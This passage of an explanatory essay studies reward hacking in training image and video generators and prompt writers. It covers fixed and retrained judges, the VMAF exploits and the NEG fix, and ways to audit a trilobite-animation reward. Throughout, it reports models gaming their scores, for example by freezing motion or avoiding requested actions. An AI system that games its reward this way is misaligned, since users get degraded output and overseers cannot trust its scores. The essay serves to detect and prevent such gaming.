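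ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is asked whether the image contains unrealistic defects. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The model's weights stay fixed, and an automatic procedure rewrites only the question, using examples that the model got wrong with the previous wording. The procedure used about 200 labelled images, and Hong and colleagues do not say whether these were separate from the 202 pairs. If the two sets overlap, 80% is probably too favourable.

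They then trained Janus-Pro with and without the additional score. These are the realism ratings that GPT-4o gave on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
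| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Every reward made the small model's images more realistic on average, even without ArtifactReward, which complicates the account of reward hacking. Images can still have defects when average realism improves, and a weak generator has a lot of room to improve. The larger model started with more realistic images, and its realism fell under HPS and GDino. These results are consistent with imperfect scores helping a poor generator and harming a better one, but two model sizes are too few to establish that.

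Another benchmark, EvalAlign, rates how faithful images are to reality and to the prompt. HPS training lowered this score slightly at both model sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854. So whether HPS training made the small model's images better or worse depends on the benchmark. Either change is much smaller than the clear rise in the trained score would suggest.

ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism rating in every row. This is better evidence than a rise in ArtifactReward's own score would be, because GPT-4o did not supply the reward, though both are automatic judges and could share some errors. With HPS, however, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547 on the small model and from 0.653 to 0.582 on the large one. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour, which would make it a minor loss.

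None of these rewards compares an image with reference photographs, and all the training was done on the generator. The experiments show how combined scores can behave, but not how well a defect judge would work with a closest-reference score or a prompt writer.

### When a second score helps

The results make sense if one looks at the errors of the scores being combined. Suppose two scores each equal true quality plus an error, the errors have the same variance $s^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$. The error in their average then has variance

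$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two equally noisy scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$) but leaves it unchanged if their errors are identical ($\rho = 1$). Adding GDino to HPS did little against structural defects because GDino gave the clean and defective images in most pairs the same score, so the ranking depended on HPS, which was close to chance. ArtifactReward could distinguish the two images in most of those pairs.

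Language models show the same limits. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which Aouad and colleagues cite, studied ensembles of reward models. According to its subtitle, these ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The trilobite system already combines two scores, but both are at their maximum for a frozen copy of a fossil photograph. Adding DINO similarity between neighbouring frames would give it a third score with the same preference. Checking for the requested action would be more useful, because stillness fails that check whenever the user asked for movement. (A motion bonus also has different errors, but it brings loopholes of its own.)

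The new score also needs enough weight. If a trick gains $g$ points on the old scores and loses $\ell$ on the new one, it lowers the total only if the new score's weight exceeds $g/\ell$. In the earlier invented example, halving all the movement gained about 37 points. A check scored from 0 to 1 could subtract at most one point before weighting, so it would need a weight above about 37 even if it detected the trick perfectly.

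A developer could avoid the weighting by using KTO's labels to mark every script that fails the check as undesirable, however smooth and fossil-like its video is, and using the other scores only to rank the rest. A still video's high scores could then no longer make up for failing the check. But if the check wrongly passes some slow or nearly still videos, their scripts may rank highest among the rest, and training would make such videos more common.

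## Does retraining the judge prevent the problem?

Drift limits and extra scores do not change the judges themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that the model keeps changing during training, so it can overfit to a fixed judge's particular errors. Developers regularly update a *retrained judge* on the model's latest outputs, so a trick that works early in training can stop working later.

### How the judge changes

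The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The judge first learns to give high scores to reference images and low scores to the model's current outputs. The model then learns to get higher scores from the updated judge, and the cycle repeats.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe the score from such a judge as approximately

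$$r(x) \approx \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how common an output $x$ is among the references and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ how common it is among the model's current outputs. The score for any kind of output therefore falls as the model produces more of it. Suppose that 10% of real clips are still. If 30% of the generated clips are still, a still clip scores log(0.1/0.3), or about −1.1. If training pushes that share to 80%, a still clip scores about −2.1 and a moving one about 1.5. In principle, the reward for freezing a video disappears as frozen videos spread.

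An early experiment in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to drawing commands by training a small network to copy handwritten digits with brush strokes. It compared a fixed reward for low pixel error with the score of a retrained judge. The network learned faster with the retrained judge and reached a lower final pixel error, even though the fixed reward targeted pixel error directly. A plausible explanation is that pixel error gives little credit for a good stroke in slightly the wrong place. The experiment is more about ease of learning than reward hacking, because a perfect copy was the right answer under either reward.

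### Learning from reference images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used retrained judges to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. They call their method Adv-GRPO. In one version, the judge begins as PickScore, a model of human preferences. The generator makes 16 images for each prompt, PickScore rates them, and GRPO updates the generator.

Mao and colleagues noticed that PickScore often gave low scores to high-quality reference images. They therefore treat a higher average score for the generated images than for the references as a sign of possible reward hacking. When this happens, they retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network, with the references as good examples and the generated images as bad ones.

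Adv-GRPO was compared with Flow-GRPO, which trains the same generator on an unchanged PickScore. Both methods raised PickScore from 21.70 to almost the same value (22.78 and 22.82), but human evaluators preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons.

However, according to the supplement to *The Image as Its Own Reward*, the generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. Either retraining never fully corrected the judge, or this warning sign also appears when nothing is wrong.

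The second version is closer to the similarity scores in this subject. The judge is a DINO network with a small classifier, called a head, on top. DINO itself stays frozen, and only the head learns to separate references from generated images. The head $h$ rates the features of the whole image, $f_{\text{cls}}$, and those of a random selection $S$ of $n$ patches:

$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{cls}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} h(f_j).$$

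The first term reflects overall content and composition, and the second reflects local texture and detail. Because the patches change at random, one convincing region is not enough for a reliably high score. This version has no trigger. The head gets ten updates for every generator update.

Plain DINO similarity scores an image on how closely it resembles a particular reference, while the head scores it on how much it looks as if it belonged among the references. Mao and colleagues trained a generator with each as the reward, and evaluators preferred the head's images to those from plain similarity in 66.3% of comparisons for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. Evaluators compared each pair of generators on 100 prompts, so even if only the prompts count as independent observations, 66.3% is more than three standard errors above an even split. They also preferred the head's images to the untrained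 generator's in 72.4% of comparisons for aesthetics.

Average DINO similarity to the references rose only from 0.592 to 0.621 during this training, which supports the view that people were responding to something other than similarity. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from retraining, because the retrained reward also uses a classifier instead of a similarity score and scores patches separately. A third condition, with a classifier trained once and never updated, would have helped isolate the effect of retraining. Since DINO stays frozen, the classifier head also cannot detect an error that leaves DINO's features unchanged.

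Mao and colleagues made the reference images with another image generator, Qwen-Image, instead of using photographs, so the judge rewarded images for resembling Qwen-Image's output. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, had GPT-5 compare generated images with real photographs, and it chose Qwen-Image's picture as the more realistic one only 18% of the time. A generator could therefore score well with the judge in Adv-GRPO while its images were still far from realistic.

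Another experiment by Mao and colleagues supports the same point. When they used anime pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 began to draw in an anime style. If the references were photographs of fossils, it would probably draw fossils.

### Still video from fixed and retrained judges

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a video generator losing motion under both kinds of judge. The researchers trained the text-to-video generator Wan2.1 on a judge that scores unfinished videos in the generator's compressed internal format. Skipping the conversion to ordinary frames saves computation, but it also lets the generator raise the score through tiny internal changes.

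With a fixed judge and nothing else to restrain training, the score approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues then added an objective that trained the generator to reproduce real videos as well. The decline became slower and harder to notice:

| Training steps | Judge's score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
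|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

These dynamic degree values mean that 49 of the 72 test videos moved before training and only 20 did afterwards. Subject consistency, which measures how alike the subject looks from frame to frame, improved as motion decreased. This is clear reward hacking, because picture quality also fell.

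(Another table in the same paper, apparently from a different run, shows almost no loss of motion at step 500 but a much larger drop in imaging quality, to 60.01. The damage from a fixed judge evidently does not always take the same form.)

Su and colleagues attribute the fixed judge's failure to the generator producing videos unlike those the judge was trained on. Their measurements support this. By the end of one run, the judge's features separated real and generated videos almost perfectly, and the generated ones clustered in a region of high scores. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Before the generator's training began, the judge already gave generated videos a higher average score than real ones (0.666 versus 0.551), an error that training then exploited.

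Retraining the judge alone did not solve the problem. With one learning rate, dynamic degree was 83.72 at step 350, well above its starting value, but fell to 16.67 by step 450. With a lower learning rate, it was 89.67 at step 300 and fell to 19.44 by step 750. Consistency and smoothness scores rose in both runs as dynamic degree fell. A developer who stopped either run at the earlier checkpoint would have concluded that retraining had produced livelier videos.

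### Three changes to the retraining

Su and colleagues propose CoRE, a method meant to make retraining stable. It updates the judge ten times for each generator update and makes three further changes.

The first is a *relative target*. In the runs that collapsed, training pushed every video towards a fixed score of 0.9. The retrained judge could barely separate real from generated videos and gave both about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training never stopped pushing. CoRE instead compares each generated video with a real one made for the same prompt. If $\ell$ is the judge's raw score, the penalty is

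$$\max\{0,\ \ell(\text{real}) - \ell(\text{generated})\}.$$

If a real video scores 2, a generated video that scores 1.5 receives a penalty of 0.5, and one that scores 2 or more receives no penalty. This removes the incentive to score higher than real footage, which is where a judge's errors are most likely to matter. The penalty was zero in 44% of the generator's updates.

The second change gives the judge *low-quality real examples*, such as real videos with static or unstable motion. A judge that learns only to separate real from generated videos can rely on traces of the generator that no viewer would notice. It also is not trained to prefer a good real video to a bad one. CoRE's judge must therefore rank good real videos above both bad real videos and generated ones.

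Su and colleagues do not test the judge without these examples, so the examples' separate effect is unknown. They say that CoRE differs from the runs that collapsed only in how it trains the generator. If so, the judges in those runs also had the low-quality examples, and the videos froze anyway. The motion-ladder study found that frozen clips are useful examples of what to reject, but if that description of the runs is accurate, they were not enough to prevent the collapse here.

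The third change is a *feature anchor*, which pulls the judge's internal features for a generated video towards those for the real video with the same prompt. The paper's appendix gives these results:

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Retrained judge, fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Retrained judge, relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
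| The same with feature anchor | 81.9 to 84.7 | 61.2 to 61.5 | 91.2 to 91.4 |

The relative target stopped the loss of motion, and the feature anchor came with a large increase in motion. The last row is from step 600 and the two above it are from step 500, so longer training could explain some of the increase. Su and colleagues say the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the matching real video. If so, some of the added motion comes from that video and may not match the prompt.

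The overall benefit is less certain. The paper's main results give CoRE an average of 84.05 over six quality measures, compared with 81.38 for the untrained generator. They also give it a dynamic degree of 86.72, a score that no whole number of the 72 test videos would produce. The two CoRE runs in the appendix average about 81.0 and 81.4 on the same six measures. By the appendix figures, CoRE increased motion but reduced picture quality and consistency, with no net gain. On the complete VBench test, which also covers how well videos match their prompts, Su and colleagues report a rise from 83.96 to 84.92.

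The experiments also didn't include a fixed judge with the relative target. Since the fixed judge preferred generated videos to real ones from the start, a relative target would often have been met already, which alone might have prevented the collapse. The results show that retraining the judge without a relative target can fail, but not that retraining was necessary.

### Judges that receive only motion

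*SHIFT* tests retraining more directly, because Ye, Yang and colleagues trained the same system with and without it. They used Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a given picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on real videos had reduced the share of its videos with noticeable motion from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the training videos contained motion.

Their first judge uses optical flow. If $I$ is the brightness of a point in the picture and $\mathbf{u}$ its estimated velocity, the flow leaves a residual

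$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I,$$

which is the change in brightness that movement does not explain. A patch of shell that moves without changing colour has a residual of zero, and a flickering patch has a large one. This suggests rewarding a small $\delta$, but Ye, Yang and colleagues found that doing so produced blurry, static videos. A still picture has no residual at all, so this score has the same false optimum as the smoothness score.

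They therefore trained the judge to recognise the pattern of residuals in real footage, which includes small changes from lighting and camera noise. With such a judge, a residual of zero everywhere can look as artificial as heavy flicker. A second judge tracks randomly chosen points through the whole clip and learns how real points move over longer periods. Both judges provide scores for GRPO-like training, with an additional objective that keeps the generator close to real videos.

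After seven rounds (epochs) of training, the results were as follows. FVD, the video counterpart of FID, is better when lower.

| Version | Appearance | VBench motion | VBench overall | Amount of motion | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| Fixed judges | 82.48 | 89.31 | 84.76 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| Retrained judges | 83.63 | 86.98 | 84.75 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

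The overall scores were nearly equal at this point. Two epochs later, the version with fixed judges had dropped to 81.90 even though its reward had kept rising. Retraining the judges prevented this collapse, and the score of that version stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

Retraining the judges did not add motion. Ye, Yang and colleagues say that retraining stabilises the process and that any gain in motion comes from the two judges' signals. The final system, with retrained judges, produces about as much motion as the original generator and is close to it on nearly every other measure. One possible reason is that a judge trained on the latest outputs keeps lowering the reward for whatever has recently changed. Retraining would then partly limit change, as a drift penalty does, but unlike an ordinary drift penalty it would act on the outputs and only where they differ from real footage.

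### What retraining costs and what it cannot correct

Retraining the judge need not take much computation compared with the rest of the training. Su and colleagues report about eight GPU-hours for CoRE, on a fairly small generator. SHIFT took 2.46 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while Flow-GRPO, which had no retrained judge, took 19.35 times as long. But SHIFT was timed on 64 processors, and each new round needs fresh videos for both the judge and the generator.

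Retraining the judge would take relatively more work for the trilobite system, because the update could make KTO's stored labels wrong. Rescoring stored videos takes little compute, but training the judge to catch new exploits requires new videos.

The more basic problem is finding data to train the judge on. The smoothness and closest-reference formulas have no learned parts to retrain, so a learned judge would have to replace them. If it replaced only the realism score, the smoothness score would continue to reward stillness. If it judged whole clips, it would need real clips of moving trilobites, which do not exist.

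Fossil photographs can't substitute for images of living trilobites, because even a perfect frame of a living trilobite would look unlike them and score badly. Retraining makes this worse because the updated judge learns to detect any remaining difference between the animation and a fossil, eventually including the fact that the animal is alive.

Motion judges like those in SHIFT partly avoid this problem. They assess movement rather than colour or texture, so one could train them on footage of living arthropods, such as horseshoe crabs. They might then reject flicker, frozen legs and stiff sliding, but they would also reject a correct trilobite gait if it differed too much from that of a horseshoe crab.

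### Has anyone tried this with a prompt writer?

None of these experiments trained a prompt writer against a retrained judge. The nearest published case with a retrained judge is probably *Generating Diverse Programs with Instruction Conditioned Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (2018), where a network turns a text instruction into a drawing program. Its judge sees both the instruction and the picture, so a good picture of the wrong thing should score badly. *PromptRL* (2026) trains a prompt writer together with an image generator rather than with a judge.

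*RealGen* used detectors of AI-generated images as judges, but seems to have kept them fixed while training its prompt writer. Ye, Zhu and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to expand short requests for the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Its reward combined two of these detectors with a score for matching the request. The model learned to add scenic detail, "flaws and imperfections", and phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

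The image generator was then trained on the same rewards. The best check on the result is Effort, a detector not used in training. The untrained generator's images had an average Effort realism score of 14.85, and GPT-5 picked them over real photographs in 12.6% of comparisons. Training the generator raised these figures to 31.71 and 43.4%, and adding rewritten prompts raised them to 38.35 and 50.2%. The prompt writer therefore seems to have improved realism and not just exploited flaws in its own judges, at least over a short run of about 230 steps.

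These results do not show that a fixed judge would stay reliable longer, or that "shot on iPhone" always makes an image more realistic. The phrase asks for a casual snapshot, which is a sensible default for a portrait but not for a Cambrian sea floor. If the phrase raised the score for every request, it would become a stock phrase like Promptist's endings. A retrained judge could give the snapshot style less credit once it became more common in the outputs than in the references.

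Prompt writing should avoid some of the problems in CoRE. Su and colleagues attribute the speed of their collapse partly to their judge scoring continuous internal values, unlike a language model's discrete tokens. CoRE also sends detailed corrections from the judge directly into the generator, which is impossible through written prompts. SHIFT and Adv-GRPO use only the judge's scores, so their methods would be easier to adapt to prompt writing, as would the relative target.

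A frozen generator creates a different difficulty, because most image generators leave some trace in their pictures, such as a characteristic texture, that rewording the prompt may not remove. A retrained judge could learn to rely on this trace and give every output a low score. Training would then depend on the small differences between these scores, which GRPO would magnify. Those differences might favour prompts for fog, darkness or film grain, because these hide the trace. The risk could be reduced by withholding fine texture from the judge, much as SHIFT withholds ordinary colour and appearance, but the judge would then also miss real faults in the texture.

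## How can one test whether a higher score means better images?

A rising training curve shows only that the score went up, whether the judge is fixed or retrained. Designers usually defend a score by showing that it agrees with people's ratings of existing images, but those images can exclude the kinds that training leads the model to produce, as in the motion-ladder study.

Suppose a score is far too high for one kind of picture that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary outputs. A test collection of 1,000 pictures has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so the flaw would probably not affect the measured agreement. Training would make those pictures more common because they score well.

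A bigger collection of images helps less than one might expect, because the number of possible images is far too large to sample, as Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*. Covering every combination of lighter and darker pixels once takes $2^N$ pictures for $N$ pixels, or more than $10^{30}$ for a 10-by-10 thumbnail.

### Searching for disagreements

Wang and Simoncelli proposed having a computer construct the pictures on which two measures disagree most, and asking people about those.

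They illustrate the method with two theories of how strongly a bright square stands out from its background. One theory uses the difference in brightness, $L_2 - L_1$, and the other divides this difference by the background's brightness, $L_1$. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100. A square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both have a difference of 20, but their ratios are 2 and 0.25. If people see much more contrast in the first square, the difference theory is wrong. To test the ratio theory, one can compare a square of 20 on 10 with a square of 100 on 50. Both have a ratio of 1, but their differences are 10 and 50.

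To compare two measures on photographs, a computer starts with a noisy copy and adjusts its pixels step by step, raising or lowering one measure while holding the other constant. Wang and Simoncelli applied this method to squared pixel error and SSIM, and five people judged 200 pairs of the resulting images. At moderate and high noise levels, people could easily pick the better of two images with the same squared error. When two images had the same SSIM, people disagreed about which was better. SSIM therefore did better, although the images showed faults in both measures.

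This method can show that a measure is flawed but not that it is sound, because a search that finds no bad picture with a good score may have got stuck before reaching one.

A prompt writer cannot adjust pixels, so a version of the test that selects from existing pictures suits it better. Ma's *Group MAD Competition* started with a pool of 94,880 distorted images and automatically picked the pairs that best separated 16 measures. For the trilobite system, one could generate a few thousand videos and pick pairs with nearly equal rewards but very different amounts of motion. If people consistently preferred the video with more motion, the reward would be missing something they care about.

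*Maximum differentiation* is still in use. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) holds the pixel error fixed while minimising various perceptual distances to the original. Minimising established measures produced unnatural artefacts, while minimising the paper's own measure preserved the picture's structure even at a very high pixel error. This result is promising, but it comes from the measure's designers.

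### Training on the measure

A more direct test is to train on a measure and ask people to judge the results. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, first checked 17 measures without training a model. They started with random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to match the original as closely as possible, according to each measure. The scores always improved substantially, but many of the pictures ended up looking worse than the compressed copy. Ding and colleagues attribute this to measures that discard information and so give different pictures the same features.

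They then used 11 measures to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a measure scored best on that measure, so poor results were not due to failed training. Twenty-five people compared pairs of outputs, with the original image shown between the two.

Many of the measures did worse than mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the pixel differences. MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, predicts existing human ratings far better than absolute error does, but training on it brought no statistically significant improvement over absolute error in any task. LPIPS and DISTS, a related measure, gave the best results in every task except noise removal. A learned measure can therefore be a good training objective, but one has to test it by training on it.

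The failures also revealed faults in particular formulas. GMSD, for example, measures how much local errors vary, not how large they are, so a large distortion that is the same everywhere can get a perfect score. A smoothness formula based only on the variance of step sizes would have the same flaw.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, found a similar mismatch when they trained a network to enlarge images. They built several measures from image-recognition networks and one from a network with random weights. The random measure came last on every benchmark of agreement with people, but training with it gave an average quality of 58.0, compared with 54.4 for a measure built on the recognition network ResNet-50 and 42.0 for one built on CLIP. When they added a retrained judge, the random measure fell to last, averaging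 55.7 while all the others were close to 62.

These averages come from four automatic judges, whose scores sometimes conflicted. One rated the images from CLIP training at 59.0, better than those from pixel error alone (54.6), while another rated them at 28.0, much worse than pixel error (48.5). If another automatic score replaces human raters, the result can therefore depend on which score is chosen.

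The problem also occurs with measures built on detailed models of human vision. *HoOPOE* (2026), a paper on holographic images, reports that optimising one such measure, CVVDP, produced images with high predicted quality that were sometimes visibly degraded.

### The history of VMAF

VIF, one of the measures that Ding and colleagues tested, led networks to exaggerate contrast. VIF is also a component of VMAF, a score that Netflix developed to estimate how good compressed video looks to viewers. VMAF combines VIF with measures of lost detail and of the difference between neighbouring frames, using a formula fitted to human ratings.

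Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, showed that simple edits to a video could raise its VMAF score. On one video, a standard contrast adjustment raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening also raised VMAF on most of the four videos tested. They did not ask viewers whether the edited videos looked better.

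Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explained the cause in a memo for Netflix. For a single patch of the picture, VIF is in essence

$$\frac{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 s^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{s^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)},$$

where $s^2$ is the amount of variation in the original patch, $g$ the factor by which processing changed its contrast, $\sigma_v^2$ the noise that processing added, and $\sigma_N^2$ the assumed noise in human vision. A perfect copy has $g = 1$ and no added noise, so it scores 1. If $s^2$ is three times $\sigma_N^2$, multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises the score to about 1.48. The formula rates the altered patch above a perfect copy.

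Netflix's variant, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), caps $g$ at 1 and puts a similar cap on the measure of lost detail. Li tested both versions on one uncompressed frame, after removing VMAF's usual upper limit of 100:

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |

On two collections of ordinary compressed video, the cap did not change the score's correlation with viewers' ratings. Yet the capped and uncapped scores differed by 65 points on a single altered frame, which no test on ordinary video would have revealed.

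NEG was meant to separate compression from enhancement so that Netflix could compare codecs (programs that compress and restore video) fairly. Li accepts that moderate sharpening can please viewers, but VMAF continues to reward sharpening after it has gone too far.

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues then attacked both versions by automatically tuning several editing methods. The most effective raised VMAF by up to 218.8%. Combining brightness adjustment with sharpening raised NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites a finding that NEG withstood one kind of preprocessing but not a different procedure that included compression.

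Siniukov and colleagues also collected 1,584 votes from 114 people on videos edited to raise ordinary VMAF. The edits raised VMAF by 46% on average, but viewers preferred the original to an edited version 58.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the videos were mostly indistinguishable. However, if the votes were spread evenly, about 530 involved an original, and if those votes were also independent, 58.3% is a clear preference. The researchers did not repeat the viewing test with videos tuned for NEG.

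Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, found much worse damage when they trained image codecs directly on NEG. For one codec, training the decoder, which restores the compressed picture, raised NEG from 79.8 to 85.1, but PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels. PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, so this fall means roughly 60 times the squared error. The pictures had horizontal lines and ringing (false echoes around edges).

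Training only the encoder raised NEG to 82.8 and lowered PSNR to 29.2. The other two codecs also degraded much less when only the encoder changed. This setup resembles prompt writing, since the encoder supplies the input to a fixed decoder much as a prompt writer does to a fixed generator. Keeping the final stage fixed seems to limit the damage but not prevent it.

Fingscheidt and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing NEG with MS-SSIM and squared error. One mixture kept about 60% of the encoder's gain in NEG while PSNR fell by only about half a decibel. They supported this with example images instead of a viewer study.

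Netflix has kept the cap. Bampis, Li and colleagues announced a new version in *VMAF v1* (June 2026), and it has NEG on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*. The cap blocks the exploit that Li analysed, but the later experiments show that the repaired score needed new optimisation tests.

### Scoring altered clips

An audit of the trilobite reward can begin before any training. Take perhaps 50 generated clips that people consider good, make altered versions, and compare their scores. The formulas already predict some of the results:

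| Altered clip | Realism score | Smoothness score | Innocent reason for a higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still reference photograph | Perfect, if identical pictures have a distance of zero | Perfect | The photograph is a realistic picture of a fossil |
| One frame repeated | Same or higher | Perfect | The moving clip flickered badly |
| Clip at half speed | Depends on the added frames | Usually higher | The original movement was too fast |
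| Difficult frames removed | Same or higher | Depends on the jump at the cut | The removed frames were faulty |

A higher total score for an altered clip indicates a loophole unless there is an innocent explanation, such as a real improvement in the clip. Most such explanations are less likely if the original clips are ones people already consider good.

Freezing a clip can never lower its total, so the test should measure how much the total rises. If freezing a clip adds 50 points and competing scripts for the same scene usually differ by 5, even slight differences in stillness could decide the ranking. If the scripts usually differ by 500, stillness matters much less.

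The slowed clip should have as many frames as the original, since the smoothness score is a sum over frames. Testing the removal of difficult frames requires two separate cuts. A good score should rise when the cut removes frames where the animal has visibly broken apart, and fall when it removes a turn that the user requested and the generator drew correctly. If the score rises both times, it does not distinguish removing errors from avoiding difficult motion.

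As with the motion ladder, these tests show what the reward would favour, but not whether training will find it.

### Keeping some photographs back

Wu and colleagues used the same fossil photographs for fine-tuning and scoring. An audit should divide them into three groups, one for fine-tuning, one for the training reward and one for testing, and keep all photographs of a specimen in the same group.

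After training the prompt writer, one can calculate the realism score against both the reward group and the test group of photographs. If the score rises from −50 to −30 against the reward group but only from −50 to −48 against the test group, most of the gain depends on the particular pictures in the reward group. This suggests copying or accidental matches, and a copy detector can help tell these apart.

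A gap between the two groups' scores can arise without reward hacking if the groups contain different poses. For example, if only the reward group contains side views, a well-drawn side view would improve only that group's score. Repeating the experiment with a different random split would show whether the gap persists. The groups should also be equal in size, so that their closest-reference scores are comparable.

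Equal gains on both groups would be evidence against memorisation but would not prove that the images were more realistic, since requests for a grey museum backdrop could raise both scores. New photographs from another museum, with different lighting and backgrounds, would provide a stronger test.

### Following the training and reading the scripts

The next test runs during training. At regular intervals, the current prompt writer produces scripts for the same 100 requests, and the unchanged generator makes several videos from each script. The auditor records the training reward, the amount of motion, and a quality score that training does not use.

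Reward hacking is likely if the training reward keeps rising while the other score falls. But the other score may have its own bias, as the conflicting judges in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues show, so one should first test it on the altered clips too. If both scores rise, they may still share a flaw, such as a bias towards motionless video.

A drop in measured motion is a warning sign if the requests called for movement. The drop may be harmless if the early videos flickered and the motion measure counted the flicker as movement. Tracking points on the legs and body could distinguish flicker from real movement, since flicker makes the points jitter while walking moves them in a regular rhythm.

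The scripts may show how the score rose. An auditor could mix scripts from before and after training, remove the labels, and have a reader mark whether each one includes the requested action, anything that hides the animal, a plain background, or words that suggest calm. If 80 of 100 scripts from before training included the requested turn or struggle, but only 45 of 100 from after training did, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to avoid the requested action.

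Changes in wording are harder to interpret. In the scene where a trilobite glides among plants, the optimised script contains "smooth" or "smoothly" three times and the original contains neither. These words might make the generator draw less motion, or the same motion with less flicker. To find out, one can add only those words to the original script, generate new videos, and check whether the requested movement is still there.

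### Asking people

Only human judgement comes close to measuring the quality the reward is supposed to represent. For each request, the same fine-tuned generator should make two videos for people to compare, one from the original prompt writer's script and one from the trained prompt writer's. The auditor should choose the requests and random draws in advance, because selecting attractive examples afterwards would bias the result.

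The procedure Ding and colleagues used adapts well to this test. Raters view two videos side by side in random order, without knowing which is which, and must choose one. A few pairs with an obvious answer identify raters who are not paying attention. Instead of an original image, raters see the user's request. They judge which animal looks more like a living trilobite and which video better shows what the user asked for.

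If the reward rose but raters show no preference for the new videos, or prefer the old ones, that points to reward hacking. If raters prefer how the new videos look but find that they match the request less well, that would suggest the trained prompt writer learned to choose easier scenes. Raters may also show no preference because the improvement is real but too subtle for ordinary viewers, such as a corrected number of body segments. Some of the raters should therefore be palaeontologists, although even they can judge only whether a gait is plausible.

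### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose that people would prefer the new videos 60% of the time. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a preference when there is none, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting one of the assumed size. For a two-sided test, the number of independent judgements is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

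The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a true preference of 70% would take only 47 judgements, while detecting one of 55% would take about 783.

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent, for example that 194 people each judge a different pair of videos. If several people judge the same pair, their answers tend to agree, because an especially good or bad video influences all of them. With $m$ judgements per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required total grows by a factor of

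$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If ten people judge each pair and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The study then needs about 544 judgements, or 55 pairs with ten raters each. Using the same rater for many pairs can also add correlation, since one person may always favour calm videos. Adding new requests is therefore usually better than collecting more opinions about the same few videos.

A study of this size can still miss a small improvement. If the true preference for the new videos were 55%, a study with 194 independent judgements would detect it only about 28% of the time. A result near 50% would therefore be weak evidence of reward hacking, and the auditor should report the range of preferences consistent with the data. If 97 of 194 raters chose the new videos, that range would be about 43% to 57%.
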